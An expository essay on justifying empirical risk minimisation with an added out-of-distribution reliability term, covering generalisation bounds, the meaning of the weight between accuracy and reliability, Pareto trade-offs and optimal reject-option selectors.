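# Empirical risk minimisation with an added reliability term: can it be justified with little human supervision?

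## Why accuracy on familiar data is not enough

Empirical risk minimisation is the standard way to train a machine-learning classifier. The designer fixes a set of candidate predictors, collects a sample of labelled examples, and picks the candidate with the lowest average loss on that sample. Loss measures how bad a prediction is. In the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the share of the sample that the predictor gets wrong.

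The designer wants a low loss on inputs that nobody has labelled yet. The expected loss on a fresh input is called the true risk, as distinct from the sample risk, which is the average loss on the training sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in the standard textbook *Understanding Machine Learning*, use the example of someone who has tasted a few papayas and wants to predict from softness and colour whether the next one will be tasty. Using the first papayas as a guide to the next assumes that every example is an independent draw from one fixed distribution, and that future inputs come from that distribution too.

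Inputs from that distribution are known data. An outlier is an input from some other distribution, typically of a class absent from training. Research papers call known data "in-distribution" and outliers "out-of-distribution". *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to measuring the uncertainty of neural networks, points out that whether an input is an outlier depends on the training set. For example, a moose is an outlier for a detector trained on street traffic but not for one trained on wildlife photographs.

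The doctoral thesis *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) opens with an object detector trained on BDD-100k, a collection of road scenes. Given a picture of a helicopter, the detector labels it with high confidence as one of the object types it was trained to recognise. The test pictures came from MS-COCO, a separate image collection, so this is a laboratory demonstration, not a real driving incident. The example is useful because the detector makes this error without being broken.

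In its last step, a typical classifier exponentiates its score for each known class and divides by the sum, so the resulting probabilities add up to one over the known classes whatever the input is. A helicopter could still get an even split, which would be a usable sign of doubt, but training on known data does not penalise a lopsided split far from that data. Du shows this with a three-way classifier trained on three clusters of points in a plane, which is overconfident in regions far from all three. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cat-dog classifier and an airplane. If the airplane has the features that separate cats from dogs, the classifier may label it confidently, even though it looks nothing like either. The paper adds that high uncertainty and being an outlier are different properties. A blurred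 photograph of an animal that might be a cat or a dog is uncertain, but it is still ordinary known data.

### The added term

Du's remedy is to change what training minimises. Equation 1.1 of the thesis reads:

argmin [ R_accuracy + α · R_reliability ]

"Argmin" picks the predictor that makes the bracket smallest. The first term is the accuracy risk, the expected loss from misclassifying known data. The second is the reliability risk, the expected loss from failing to tell known data from outliers. The non-negative weight α sets how much the second term counts relative to the first, and the whole bracket is the combined risk. When α is zero, the objective is only the accuracy risk. Du offers these readings of the two terms as an example, so the equation is more a template than a single method.

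The reliability risk concerns the selector, the part of the system that accepts an input for classification or rejects it. The selector usually computes a score and compares it with a threshold, so it is itself a binary classifier. It errs when it rejects known data or accepts an outlier. The false acceptance rate is the fraction of outliers it accepts. Rejecting more inputs of every kind lowers this rate, so researchers often report it at the threshold where the selector accepts 95% of known data, and call the result FPR95.

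*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* lists among its basic desiderata that a method for detecting outliers should be easy to apply to a finished model without retraining. Du's objective requires retraining. To justify this, the added term has to perform better than a score that can be added to an existing classifier.

The bigger problem is the need for labels. Right after the equation, Du concedes that the reliability risk "requires large-scale human annotations", meaning that people must mark inputs as known or outlier. Such labels are expensive because the space of possible outliers is so large. Someone can photograph helicopters, but moose and many other things might also turn up on a road. Yet the goal stated in *Teach AI What It Doesn't Know* (Du, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk, is for reliability "to be optimized alongside accuracy with minimal human supervision". In place of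 the missing labels, Du's own work uses outliers generated during training and unlabelled data collected in deployment. Another option is to pay people to label a few well-chosen inputs.

### What it takes to justify a learning rule

Justifying a learning rule means giving a reason to expect it to serve a stated goal better than the alternatives. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, calls this a means-ends argument: anyone who wants a certain guarantee must do a certain thing. For empirical risk minimisation, the goal is low true risk.

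Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a predictor that stores the label of every papaya in the sample and answers "not tasty" for all others. Its sample risk is zero, but its true risk in their example is one half. So low sample risk does not guarantee low true risk if the designer allows every conceivable predictor. The guarantee needs a restricted set of candidates, H, fixed before anyone looks at the data. Goel (2025), in *Application*, a lecture on the mathematics of machine learning, derives it in two steps for a finite H with |H| members, a sample of n examples, and a loss that always lies between 0 and 1.

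Take a single predictor h first. Its losses on the n examples are independent draws whose expected value is the true risk R(h), and the sample risk R̂(h) is their average. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, limits the chance of a gap larger than ε:

P( |R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

This covers a predictor chosen in advance. Training chooses one after looking at the data, so the gap has to be small for every candidate at once. The chance that at least one of several bad events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that some candidate in H has a gap above ε is at most 2|H| exp(−2nε²). Set that equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies:

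|R̂(h) − R(h)| ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / 2n )

With 1,000 predictors, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is about 6.9 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.7. Their sum divided by 20,000 is about 0.00053, and the square root of that gives a bound of about 0.023. A predictor that gets 5% of the sample wrong therefore has a true error between 2.7% and 7.3%, unless the sample is among the 5% for which the bound can fail. A million predictors would raise the bound only to 0.030, because it depends on the logarithm of the size of H.

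The winner's true risk is also at most 2ε (0.046 in the example) above that of the best candidate in H. This is because the winner's true risk is at most its sample risk plus ε, its sample risk is no higher than the best candidate's, and the best candidate's sample risk is at most its true risk plus ε. Sterkenburg treats the two results as separate justifications, and the first matters even when H is a bad choice. If no candidate in H is good, the winner's sample risk will probably be high, and the designer can see that and start again.

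This guarantee is uninformative for a large neural network, even on known data. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David note that a predictor with d parameters, each stored in 64 bits, belongs to a set of at most 2^(64d) predictors. For a million parameters, ln|H| is then about 44 million, and with 10,000 examples the bound is roughly 47, for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. A separate test sample gives a useful bound. After training there is only one predictor to check, so |H| is 1, and 10,000 fresh labelled examples are enough to estimate its true risk to within 0.014.

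### Where the guarantee stops

The reliability risk has two parts, the chance that the selector rejects a known input and the false acceptance rate, and the same argument works only for the first. The training sample consists of n known inputs, so for a limited set of selectors the bound applies unchanged to the chance of rejection. Bounding the false acceptance rate in the same way would require averaging the loss over outliers in the sample, but the sample contains none. With n = 0, Hoeffding's inequality only shows that a probability is at most 2, which is uninformative. A separate test sample does not help, because there are no outliers to set aside for it.

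A cleverer inequality would not fix this. Consider a selector that accepts everything. It never rejects known data, so on the part of the reliability risk that the sample can measure its score is perfect, and its false acceptance rate is 100%. Or imagine two cities with identical traffic, where the only outliers are helicopters in one and moose in the other. A training sample of known data looks the same in both, so no training procedure can tailor the selector to the right city, however many cars and pedestrians the sample contains. (Whether assumptions about the outliers can repair this is the subject of a set of impossibility theorems.)

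Adding labelled outliers restores the guarantee, but only for future outliers from the same distribution. With 10,000 labelled helicopter pictures and 1,000 candidate selectors, the designer would know the false acceptance rate on helicopters to within 0.023, but would know nothing about the rate on moose. The worry about outliers is that future ones may not resemble the labelled sample.

Designers have long added a penalty for complexity to the sample risk, a technique called regularisation, and Sterkenburg gives a careful justification for one version of it. The designer sorts the candidates into groups of increasing complexity and assigns each group a weight w in advance. The rule then minimises the sample risk plus a penalty that is, up to a constant factor, √( (V − ln w − ln δ) / n ), where V measures how many different patterns of labels a group can fit. This looks like Du's equation,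 but the penalty is derived in the same way as the bound above. It is the possible gap between sample risk and true risk, so adding it to the sample risk gives an upper limit on the true risk that the designer can compute without further data.

Unlike a regulariser, Du's second term measures a different failure on different inputs, and computing it requires data that the designer does not have. The justification for regularisation therefore does not apply to it, and the term needs its own.

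### Justified relative to a model

That argument need not be free of assumptions. Empirical risk minimisation has no assumption-free justification either, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*. These theorems seem to show that no learning method is better than any other. In the paper's example, a bowl of oatmeal is either tasty or not on each of three mornings, which gives eight possible histories. Any rule for predicting the next bowl from the earlier ones makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over all eight, every rule is wrong half the time.

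David Wolpert, who proved the best-known of these theorems, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this average gives every history equal weight, which amounts to assuming that past bowls carry no information about future ones, and that Wolpert never justified the assumption. They do accept a weaker lesson, that no rule using data alone succeeds in every situation where some rule would. But empirical risk minimisation uses both the data and the set H, which they call the model. Whatever H the designer supplies, the method ends up near the best predictor in it, while a method that picked the predictor with the highest sample risk would end up near the worst. This is a reason to prefer empirical risk minimisation, relative to the model. It does not justify the choice of H or the assumption of independent draws from one distribution.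 They say the latter assumption can be relaxed to a somewhat weaker one of stationarity, "but not much beyond".

This seems the right standard for Du's objective too. A defender may assume something about where outliers lie, or about which data can stand in for them, and argue from that assumption. But such an assumption is much harder to check than a choice of H. A poor H probably results in a high sample risk, whereas a poor assumption about outliers can't be detected from the known data. The selector can be right about every picture anyone has collected and still accept the helicopter.

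The added term must pass three tests. First, the objective must be the right one, so that a predictor with the lowest possible combined risk would be the predictor the designer wanted. Li and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, arguing that even training on a collection of real outliers doesn't fix the mismatch between learning to classify and learning to detect outliers. Second, it must be possible to estimate the added term, from whatever replaces the labels, closely enough for the estimate to track the real false acceptance rate. Third, minimising the term with a finite sample and an ordinary training run must work on outliers that nobody had in mind.

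## What the weight between accuracy and reliability means

Du's objective can only be the right one if α is right, and the equation doesn't specify α. A designer could choose it by working out how bad each kind of error is, by finding the weight that keeps one risk within a set limit, or by trying several values and keeping the one that scores best, and an α of 0.1 would mean something different in each case.

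### The weight as a cost

Suppose that a fraction π of the inputs in deployment are outliers, and that accepting one costs c times as much as misclassifying a known input. For now, let the reliability risk be the false acceptance rate alone, and let the accuracy risk cover every mistake on known data. The expected cost per input, in units of one misclassification, is then:

(1 − π) · R_accuracy + π · c · R_reliability

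Dividing by 1 − π does not change which predictor is cheapest, and it gives Du's objective with

α = πc / (1 − π)

If 1% of inputs are outliers and c is 10, α is 0.1/0.99, or about 0.10. A million inputs would then include 10,000 outliers and 990,000 other inputs. One percentage point of accuracy risk is 9,900 misclassifications. One point of false acceptance is 100 accepted outliers, which are as bad as 1,000 misclassifications, or about a tenth of 9,900.

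Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) arrive at the same factor from a fuller list of costs in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*. They assign one cost to accepting an outlier and another to correctly rejecting one, and c is the first minus the second. Correct rejections often have a cost too. For example, a car that rightly stops for a helicopter still delays its passengers. If accepting the helicopter costs 10 and stopping for it costs 2, c is 8 and α drops to 0.08.

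On this reading, c and π determine α, but both are hard to obtain. Franc and colleagues point out that the costs often come in different physical units, so there may be no obvious way to convert one into the other. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024), a later paper by the same three researchers, describes π as unknown and often changing over time. This matters a lot because α is almost proportional to π when outliers are rare. With c fixed at 10, α is 0.01 if one input in a thousand is an outlier and 1.1 if one in ten is. A car that leaves the motorway for an airfield might need a weight a hundred times larger, even though the costs of the errors are unchanged.

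The formula can also be used in reverse to check published weights. In its main experiments, *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives accepted outliers a weight of 0.75 and misclassified known data a weight of 0.25, so α is 3. Half of the test inputs are outliers, so c is also 3, which seems reasonable. Someone who used the same α on a street where 1% of inputs are outliers would be treating one accepted outlier as being as bad as 297 misclassifications, probably without noticing.

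### The weight as the price of a limit

A designer may find it easier to limit how many outliers the selector accepts than to decide how much each accepted outlier matters relative to accuracy. The designer could require that the selector accept at most 10% of outliers, and then look for the predictor with the lowest accuracy risk among those that comply.

Suppose that tightening the limit on reliability risk from 10% to 9% raises the lowest achievable accuracy risk from 5.0% to 5.2%. Accuracy risk then rises by 0.2 points per point of tightening. This rate is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, and it corresponds to the weight α. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), a paper arguing for explicit limits in deep learning, shows when the two formulations agree. If both risks are convex functions of the model's parameters (roughly, bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys),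 the best predictor under the limit also minimises the weighted sum, provided α equals the multiplier.

Nobody knows the multiplier before solving the problem with the limit. When Ramirez and colleagues required a network to have at least half its parameters set to zero, finding a suitable fixed weight took seven full training runs. They instead propose adjusting the weight during training, raising it while the model violates the limit and lowering it when the model more than satisfies the limit.

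The researchers compared a fixed weight with a moving one on a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or lower, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or higher. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the moving weight, and 15 of them hit the target. The moving weight gave 84% accuracy, against 74% for the fixed weight that came closest to the target. A finer search might have found a fixed weight that worked, as the researchers admit, but the designer would have had to do that search.

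A limit is also easier to check. Anyone can ask whether a selector accepts more than 10% of some set of outliers, whereas lowering α relaxes the requirement and looks like routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a weight is fine for a mere preference, and that a model can meet a limit on its training data and break it on new data. With outliers there is a worse problem, since enforcing the 10% limit means measuring the false acceptance rate during training, and known data cannot provide that measurement. (Constrained training on wild data is one attempt to supply it.)

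The choice of what to limit also matters. Narasimhan and colleagues cap the share of all inputs that the selector may reject, which they think users may find more natural than setting every cost. But if the cap is 5% and outliers make up 10% of inputs, even a perfect selector must accept half of the outliers. Franc and colleagues (2024) instead set a minimum share of known data that the selector must accept, and keep a relative cost for accepted outliers. None of the quantities in that problem depends on π, so its solution doesn't either.

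Their 2023 paper also has a version with limits on both rates. In an example on synthetic data, the selector had to accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of outliers, and one of the four methods compared could not meet both limits. A weighted sum would still have given that method a score, perhaps a good one for some weights.

### The weight as a setting

In most experiments α is neither a cost nor a price. Du trains an object detector by minimising the sum of a classification loss, a loss for misplacing the box around the object, and β times an "uncertainty" loss for failing to separate known objects from artificial outliers. β is the α of the general equation, but none of these losses counts errors. Du considers the error count intractable to minimise and replaces it with a smooth substitute, the negative logarithm of the probability that the selector assigns to the right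 answer.

The substitute changes what the weight multiplies. The loss is 0.9 if the selector gives an outlier a 60% chance of being known data, and 4.6 if it gives a 99% chance. With a threshold of one half, each counts as one accepted outlier. The share of outliers in deployment does not enter the loss, so β cannot equal πc/(1 − π) except by accident.

Ramirez and colleagues write that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own". It depends on the units of the terms it balances. If one programmer averages the second loss over ten artificial outliers and another adds it up, the first needs a β ten times as large for the same training run. Values of β from different papers are therefore not comparable, and a value that works for one network may fail for another. A designer can still choose β by trial, but this requires some outliers to test on, and the designer learns only which β works for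 those outliers and that network.

### Where to count the rejection of known data

So far the reliability risk has been the false acceptance rate alone. The theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) counts errors the same way. It minimises (1 − a)·R_in + a·R_out, which corresponds to α = a/(1 − a). R_in is the expected loss on known data, and it counts a rejected known input as an error, just like a misclassified one. R_out is the expected loss on outliers, so only accepted outliers add to it.

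Du divides the errors differently. The uncertainty loss, weighted by β, penalises both outliers mistaken for known objects and known objects mistaken for outliers. So the penalty for rejecting known data is in the uncertainty loss rather than the first term.

This can reverse the effect of raising α. Consider two invented systems, one strict and one lenient:

| Share of inputs | Strict | Lenient |
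|---|---|---|
| Known inputs accepted but misclassified | 4% | 5% |
| Known inputs rejected | 30% | 5% |
| Outliers accepted | 5% | 20% |

With Fang and colleagues' bookkeeping and a loss of 1 for every error, the strict system scores 0.34 + 0.05α and the lenient one 0.10 + 0.20α. The lenient system has the lower, better score until α reaches 1.6, and the strict one does after that. With Du's bookkeeping, the scores are 0.04 + 0.35α and 0.05 + 0.25α, so the strict system is better only when α is below 0.1. A designer using Du's bookkeeping who raised α from 0.05 to 0.5 to make the system safer would switch to the lenient system and accept four times as many outliers.

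If training finds the true minimum, raising α never increases the term it multiplies. For Fang and colleagues, that term is the false acceptance rate. For Du, it is the sum of two error rates, which can fall because the selector rejects less known data. In practice, Du sets the acceptance threshold after training, typically so that the selector accepts 95% of known data. The threshold then mainly determines how cautious the finished system is, while β affects how well the scores separate the two groups.

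There are three kinds of error (misclassifying known data, rejecting it, and accepting outliers), so a designer needs to set two relative penalties, but α is only one number. Fang and colleagues' version assigns a loss of 1 to every error, so rejecting a known input is as bad as misclassifying it, although the usual reason for having a reject option is that rejecting an input is less bad than misclassifying it. Du's version ties the two penalties together. If α is 0.1 and π is 1%, the penalty for rejecting a known input is a tenth of that for a misclassification, and the penalty for accepting an outlier is 9.9 times that for a misclassification. Both values may be sensible, but they were not chosen separately. Narasimhan and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each of the three errors its own term, with two free constants to set their relative weights.

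### Trade-offs that a weighted sum misses

Even a designer who has settled the bookkeeping may find that some predictors are out of reach. Suppose training can produce only these three:

| Predictor | Accuracy risk | Reliability risk | Combined, α = 0.1 | Combined, α = 0.2 | Combined, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
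| C | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, meaning that any alternative that lowers one risk raises the other, and together they form the Pareto front. But no value of α makes B the minimum, because B beats A only when α is above 0.35 and beats C only when α is below 0.1. As α rises, the minimum switches from A to C at 0.2, and the reliability risk drops directly from 0.60 to 0.10.

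Each predictor can be plotted as a point, with accuracy risk on the horizontal axis and reliability risk on the vertical axis. Predictors with equal combined risk then lie on a straight, downward-sloping line, and α sets its slope. Minimising the combined risk means sliding this line away from the origin until it first meets a predictor. B lies above the straight segment from A to C, so the line meets A or C before B, whatever its slope.

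Losing B does not matter if the designer can choose between networks at random. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023), a study of weighted sums of losses, proposes a system that picks one of two networks at random for each input. The system's expected risks are the averages of the two networks' risks, weighted by how often each is used. Using A half the time and C half the time gives an accuracy risk of 0.10 and a reliability risk of 0.35, both lower than B's. If A is used between 30% and 60% of the time, both risks are no higher than B's.

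The coin's drawbacks are that its average is only meaningful over many inputs and that the same helicopter might be rejected in one frame and accepted in the next. A designer who has to ship one deterministic predictor, with an accuracy risk of at most 0.12 and a reliability risk of at most 0.40, has to use B. The designer can find B by minimising reliability risk among predictors with an accuracy risk of at most 0.12. Another option is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scales one of the two risks and then minimises the larger. If the accuracy risk is multiplied by three, the larger value is 0.60 for A, 0.40 for B and 0.45 for C, so this method also selects B.

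If the set of achievable points is convex, meaning that the segment between any two of them is also achievable, then every Pareto-optimal point minimises the weighted sum for some α. Hu and colleagues note that convexity of every loss is also sufficient. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition, but randomising between networks makes the points on those segments achievable, and so makes the set convex.

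Even then, α may not determine a single point. At α = 0.2, every mixture of A and C has the same combined risk, while a slightly smaller weight gives pure A and a slightly larger one gives pure C. A designer who wants the half-and-half mixture has to specify it another way, for example by limiting the reliability risk to 0.35.

Hu and colleagues studied when a weighted sum misses achievable trade-offs in linear networks that share one hidden layer across several regression tasks. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can do its best on all of them at once, so the front shrinks to a single point and every weighting reaches it. With fewer units, the tasks compete. The achievable set is then made up of several curved surfaces, at least in the two cases they could analyse (a single unit, and one unit fewer than the number of tasks), and a weighted sum can miss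 points where the surfaces meet, which tend to be the balanced solutions. On three tasks from a robot-arm data set, 100,000 random weightings produced solutions clustered around good performance on one or two tasks, while two algorithms built for multiple objectives found more balanced solutions.

This is weaker evidence against Du's objective than it looks. For a single hidden unit, a weighted sum reaches the whole front if the signs of some tasks' best predictors can be flipped so that no two are negatively correlated. With two tasks, such as accuracy and reliability, flipping at most one sign always achieves this, so the failure needs at least three tasks. But Hu and colleagues assume linear networks and tasks that share inputs, whereas the two risks here concern different inputs, so their theorem does not settle whether a weighted sum can reach the whole front for Du's objective.

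Experimental results are more favourable to weighted sums. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, added up the task losses, used standard regularisation, and matched or beat more complex optimisers on popular benchmarks. Hu and colleagues do not dispute those results but say that existing theory fails to explain them. *AutoScale* (2025) accepts that weighted sums miss the non-convex parts of a front and that they often do as well as the alternatives anyway. It treats finding good weights without repeated training runs as the main open problem. *Hedging on the Frontier* (2026) still warns that a method limited to learning how to combine the risks from a fixed family of formulas can fail when the front is not convex.

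For Du's objective, missing B is probably a minor problem. In the multi-task experiments, the researchers could measure every loss, so they could plot the front and see which points they had missed. But a designer with only known data cannot measure the reliability risk of A, B or C.

### When nobody knows the outlier share

π is also unknown, because a training sample of known data contains no information about how common outliers will be. Fang and colleagues allow it to take any value from 0 up to, but not including, 1. If every error has a loss of 1, the expected loss in deployment is (1 − π)·R_in + π·R_out, so π is itself the weight, and without knowing it we can't tell which objective to minimise. They therefore ask for a learning algorithm whose predictor is close to the best available at every weight, so that the true value of π no longer matters.

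This is a demanding requirement for a single predictor. In the example above, A is best at α = 0.1 and C is best at α = 1, where A's combined risk is 0.65 and C's is 0.25. None of the three predictors is close to the best at both weights. The requirement is reasonable only when accuracy and reliability hardly conflict, so that one predictor can do nearly as well as possible on both.

It is less demanding to let the algorithm return a different predictor for each weight and choose among them once someone has estimated π. In *On the sample complexity of semi-supervised multi-objective learning*, Wegel, So and colleagues (2025) show that for K classification tasks in which every error has a loss of 1, this requires a number of labelled examples at least proportional to Kd/ε². ε is the tolerated excess over the best achievable weighted sum, and d is the VC dimension of the set of candidates,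 a measure of how many inputs they can label in every possible way. This requirement stays the same even if the algorithm already has the best possible classifier for each separate task and unlimited unlabelled inputs from all of them.

For smoother losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, the algorithm needs only enough labelled data to learn each task separately. It can then use unlabelled inputs to learn which task an input is more likely to come from, so the model can favour that task when it has to compromise. But this does not help a designer who has no outliers, because Wegel and colleagues' unlabelled inputs come sorted by task. If the second task is to reject outliers, sorting an input into that task already labels it as an outlier.

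## The best possible predictor under the combined risk

Suppose the designer knew exactly how often each input occurs among known data and among outliers, and how probable each label is. The designer could then calculate the predictor with the lowest combined risk directly. If that predictor were not the one the designer wanted, no amount of data could fix the objective.

### Deciding one input at a time

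Narasimhan and colleagues put a weight of c_in on the share of known inputs that the selector rejects, c_out on the false acceptance rate, and 1 − c_in − c_out on the share of known inputs that the selector accepts but the classifier gets wrong. They allow every possible predictor, so they can choose the decision for each input independently of the others.

Let p_in(x) be the probability of input x among known data and p_out(x) its probability among outliers (for continuous inputs, these are densities). Accepting x and giving it the label y adds this much to the total:

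(1 − c_in − c_out) · p_in(x) · (1 − P(y | x)) + c_out · p_out(x)

P(y | x) is the probability that y is the right label if x is known data. Rejecting x adds c_in · p_in(x) instead. The cheapest label is always the most probable one. Dividing both costs by p_in(x) then gives the best selector, which rejects x when

(1 − c_in − c_out) · (1 − highest class probability) + c_out · density ratio > c_in

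The density ratio is p_out(x)/p_in(x), which is how probable the input is among outliers divided by how probable it is among known data. With c_in = 0.2 and c_out = 0.1, the rule treats three invented road pictures as follows:

| Input | Highest class probability | Density ratio | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear picture of a car | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.035 + 0.01 = 0.045 | accept |
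| Helicopter with car-like features | 0.95 | 2 | 0.035 + 0.20 = 0.235 | reject |
| Blurred shape, car or van | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.28 + 0.01 = 0.29 | reject |

The selector adds the two kinds of doubt, so together they can lead it to reject an input when neither would be enough alone. For example, it rejects an input with a highest class probability of 0.80 and a density ratio of 1, which scores 0.14 + 0.10 = 0.24. A selector with a separate threshold for each kind of doubt can fail to reject such inputs. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) studies selectors with two thresholds, which accept an input only if one score marks it as known data and another marks its label as trustworthy. The paper reports large gains over a single score when the outliers were very different from the known data, but only marginal gains when they were similar. On the paper's measure,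 two thresholds can never do worse than one, because the designer can set either threshold so that every input passes it, so only the size of the gain is evidence.

If p_in(x) is zero, rejecting x adds nothing to the combined risk, so the best selector rejects it whatever the outliers are like. The exact value of the density ratio therefore matters only where known data and outliers overlap.

Two older rules are special cases. The first is Chow's rule, which *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces to a 1957 paper by Chow. It applies when c_out is zero, so outliers don't affect the decision. The selector then rejects x when the chance of a wrong label exceeds c_in/(1 − c_in), which is the cost of a rejection relative to that of a misclassification. With c_in = 0.2 the limit is 0.25, so the selector rejects any input whose highest class probability is below 0.75.

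If c_in and c_out add up to one, misclassifications drop out instead, and the selector rejects x when the density ratio exceeds c_in/c_out. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) derives the same form of selector from the 1933 Neyman–Pearson lemma. Among all selectors that reject a given share of known data, one that thresholds the density ratio catches the most outliers, because it first rejects inputs where outliers are most common relative to known data.

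### The ideal selector under other bookkeeping

The same arithmetic works for the two simpler objectives, which have only one weight. Here p is the highest class probability and g is the density ratio. Fang and colleagues assign a loss of 1 to every error on known data, including a rejection. Accepting then gives a loss of (1 − p) + α·g and rejecting gives a loss of 1, so their ideal selector rejects when α·g > p.

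That selector never rejects an input just because it is ambiguous. A guess about the blurred shape has a 60% chance of being right, while rejecting known data always counts as an error, so the selector accepts the shape unless α is above 6. This objective is therefore unsuitable for a designer who wants ambiguous pictures passed to a human, however well it is minimised.

Du's objective weights both of the selector's errors by α, so the ideal selector rejects an input when (1 − p) + α·g > α, where p is the highest class probability. At α = 0.1 it rejects every input with p below 0.9, but at α = 0.5 it is certain to reject only those with p below 0.5. Raising α can therefore make a system more lenient.

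### A version that does not need the outlier share

In the cost-based model of Franc and colleagues (2023), the ideal selector rejects an input when the expected misclassification loss plus α·g exceeds the cost of rejecting a known input. Here g is the density ratio and α is πc/(1 − π), the weight from the cost reading, so the rule depends on the outlier share π. Suppose c is 10, a rejection costs a quarter as much as a misclassification, and the classifier gives its label a 95% probability. If 1% of inputs are outliers, the selector rejects when g is above about 2. If 10% are outliers, it rejects when g is above 0.18.

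Franc and colleagues (2024) avoid this dependence with their floor on the acceptance of known data. Among the predictors that accept at least a share t of known inputs, the designer wants the lowest value of

selective risk + α · false acceptance rate

The selective risk is the average loss on accepted known inputs. (The paper weights the two terms by 1 − a and a, as Fang and colleagues do.)

The solution takes three steps. First, an optimal selector can sit exactly at the floor. If it accepts more known data than required, the designer can scale down every acceptance probability by the same factor, which leaves the selective risk unchanged and cannot raise the false acceptance rate. Second, once the accepted share is fixed at t, accepting an input x costs r(x)/t + α·g(x) per unit of known data accepted, where r(x) is the expected loss from the classifier's label. Third, the designer accepts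 the cheapest inputs first and stops at the floor. Multiplying the cost by t does not change the order, so the selector ranks inputs by

s(x) = r(x) + α · t · g(x)

and accepts those below a threshold λ. If many inputs have a score of exactly λ, it may have to accept some of them at random to hit the floor.

Neither the score nor the threshold depends on π, because each rate concerns known data alone or outliers alone. The designer can set λ using only known data, by ranking a sample by score and cutting the ranking at the share t. But the density ratio still depends on what the outliers are. A designer who wants the lowest total cost also needs π to choose α, so the floor helps only if the designer cares about the two rates themselves.

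The best score is also the expected loss plus a multiple of the density ratio in two versions that use limits instead of costs. The 2023 paper's version sets limits on both acceptance rates, and another sets limits on the share of known data accepted and the share of accepted inputs that are known. Whether the designer starts from costs or limits therefore affects only the multiple, the threshold, and any random choices at the threshold.

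In the paper's synthetic example, the selector that used only the expected loss could not meet both the 70% and 20% limits. The selector that used only the density ratio met them, and the classifier got 15.7% of the accepted known inputs wrong. The best combination of the two reduced this to 13.3%.

### Why the ideal classifier does not change

In all these versions, the ideal classifier is the Bayes classifier, which is also the target of ordinary empirical risk minimisation. It picks the label with the lowest expected loss, which is the most probable label if every error counts the same. This is optimal because, once the selector has accepted an input, no other label has a lower expected loss, whatever the selector does elsewhere. Accuracy and reliability therefore conflict only over which inputs to accept, because the selector has to divide its rejections between likely mistakes and likely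 outliers.

If a classifier's labels get worse as α rises, the cause must therefore be a limited model or imperfect training. This could happen because the classifier and the selector usually share a network, and features that distinguish the known classes may not distinguish known data from outliers. Li and colleagues (2025) trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which did not require it to tell cats from dogs, and then tested it on dogs. A detector that measured how far an input's features were from those of the training data ranked a dog as more unusual than a known image 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

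They also trained a linear classifier on the features of four ImageNet networks, using labelled examples of the outliers it would be tested on, and it still could not clearly separate the harder outliers from known data. They call the remaining error irreducible. That is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might get more out of the same features, but the result does suggest a reason for retraining. A score added to a finished network can use only the features that the network kept, whereas an added training term can change them. The change is useful only if training includes something that resembles the outliers.

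Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture twice on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. CutMix made the network better at one job, detecting handwritten digits as outliers, but worse at the other, recognising its own mistakes on photographs from the 100 classes.

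### Why confidence cannot replace the density ratio

A classifier already produces a highest class probability, usually called its confidence. Narasimhan and colleagues show that rejecting inputs with low confidence, without using the density ratio, can fail badly even in a setting that seems to favour this approach, where the outliers are the members of one class that was missing from training.

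Suppose a detector's only classes are car and pedestrian, and the missing class is moose. One picture is a car with probability 0.90 and a pedestrian with probability 0.10. Another is a car with probability 0.09, a pedestrian with probability 0.01 and a moose with probability 0.90. A perfect classifier for the two known classes divides the probabilities of car and pedestrian by their sum, so its confidence is 0.90 for both pictures and no threshold on confidence can separate them.

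For pure outlier detection, the best selector rejects a picture when the probability of a moose exceeds a cutoff, which depends on the weights and on how common moose are. Narasimhan and colleagues rewrite this rule in terms of confidence, so that the selector rejects a picture when the confidence is higher than a limit. The limit is the largest true probability of any known class, divided by one minus the cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, the limit is 0.90/0.5 = 1.8 for the first picture, which no confidence can reach, and 0.09/0.5 = 0.18 for the second, which its confidence of 0.90 exceeds. High confidence is not a sign of an outlier in general, because the limit differs from picture to picture. Calculating the limit also requires the probability of a moose, which the classifier does not have.

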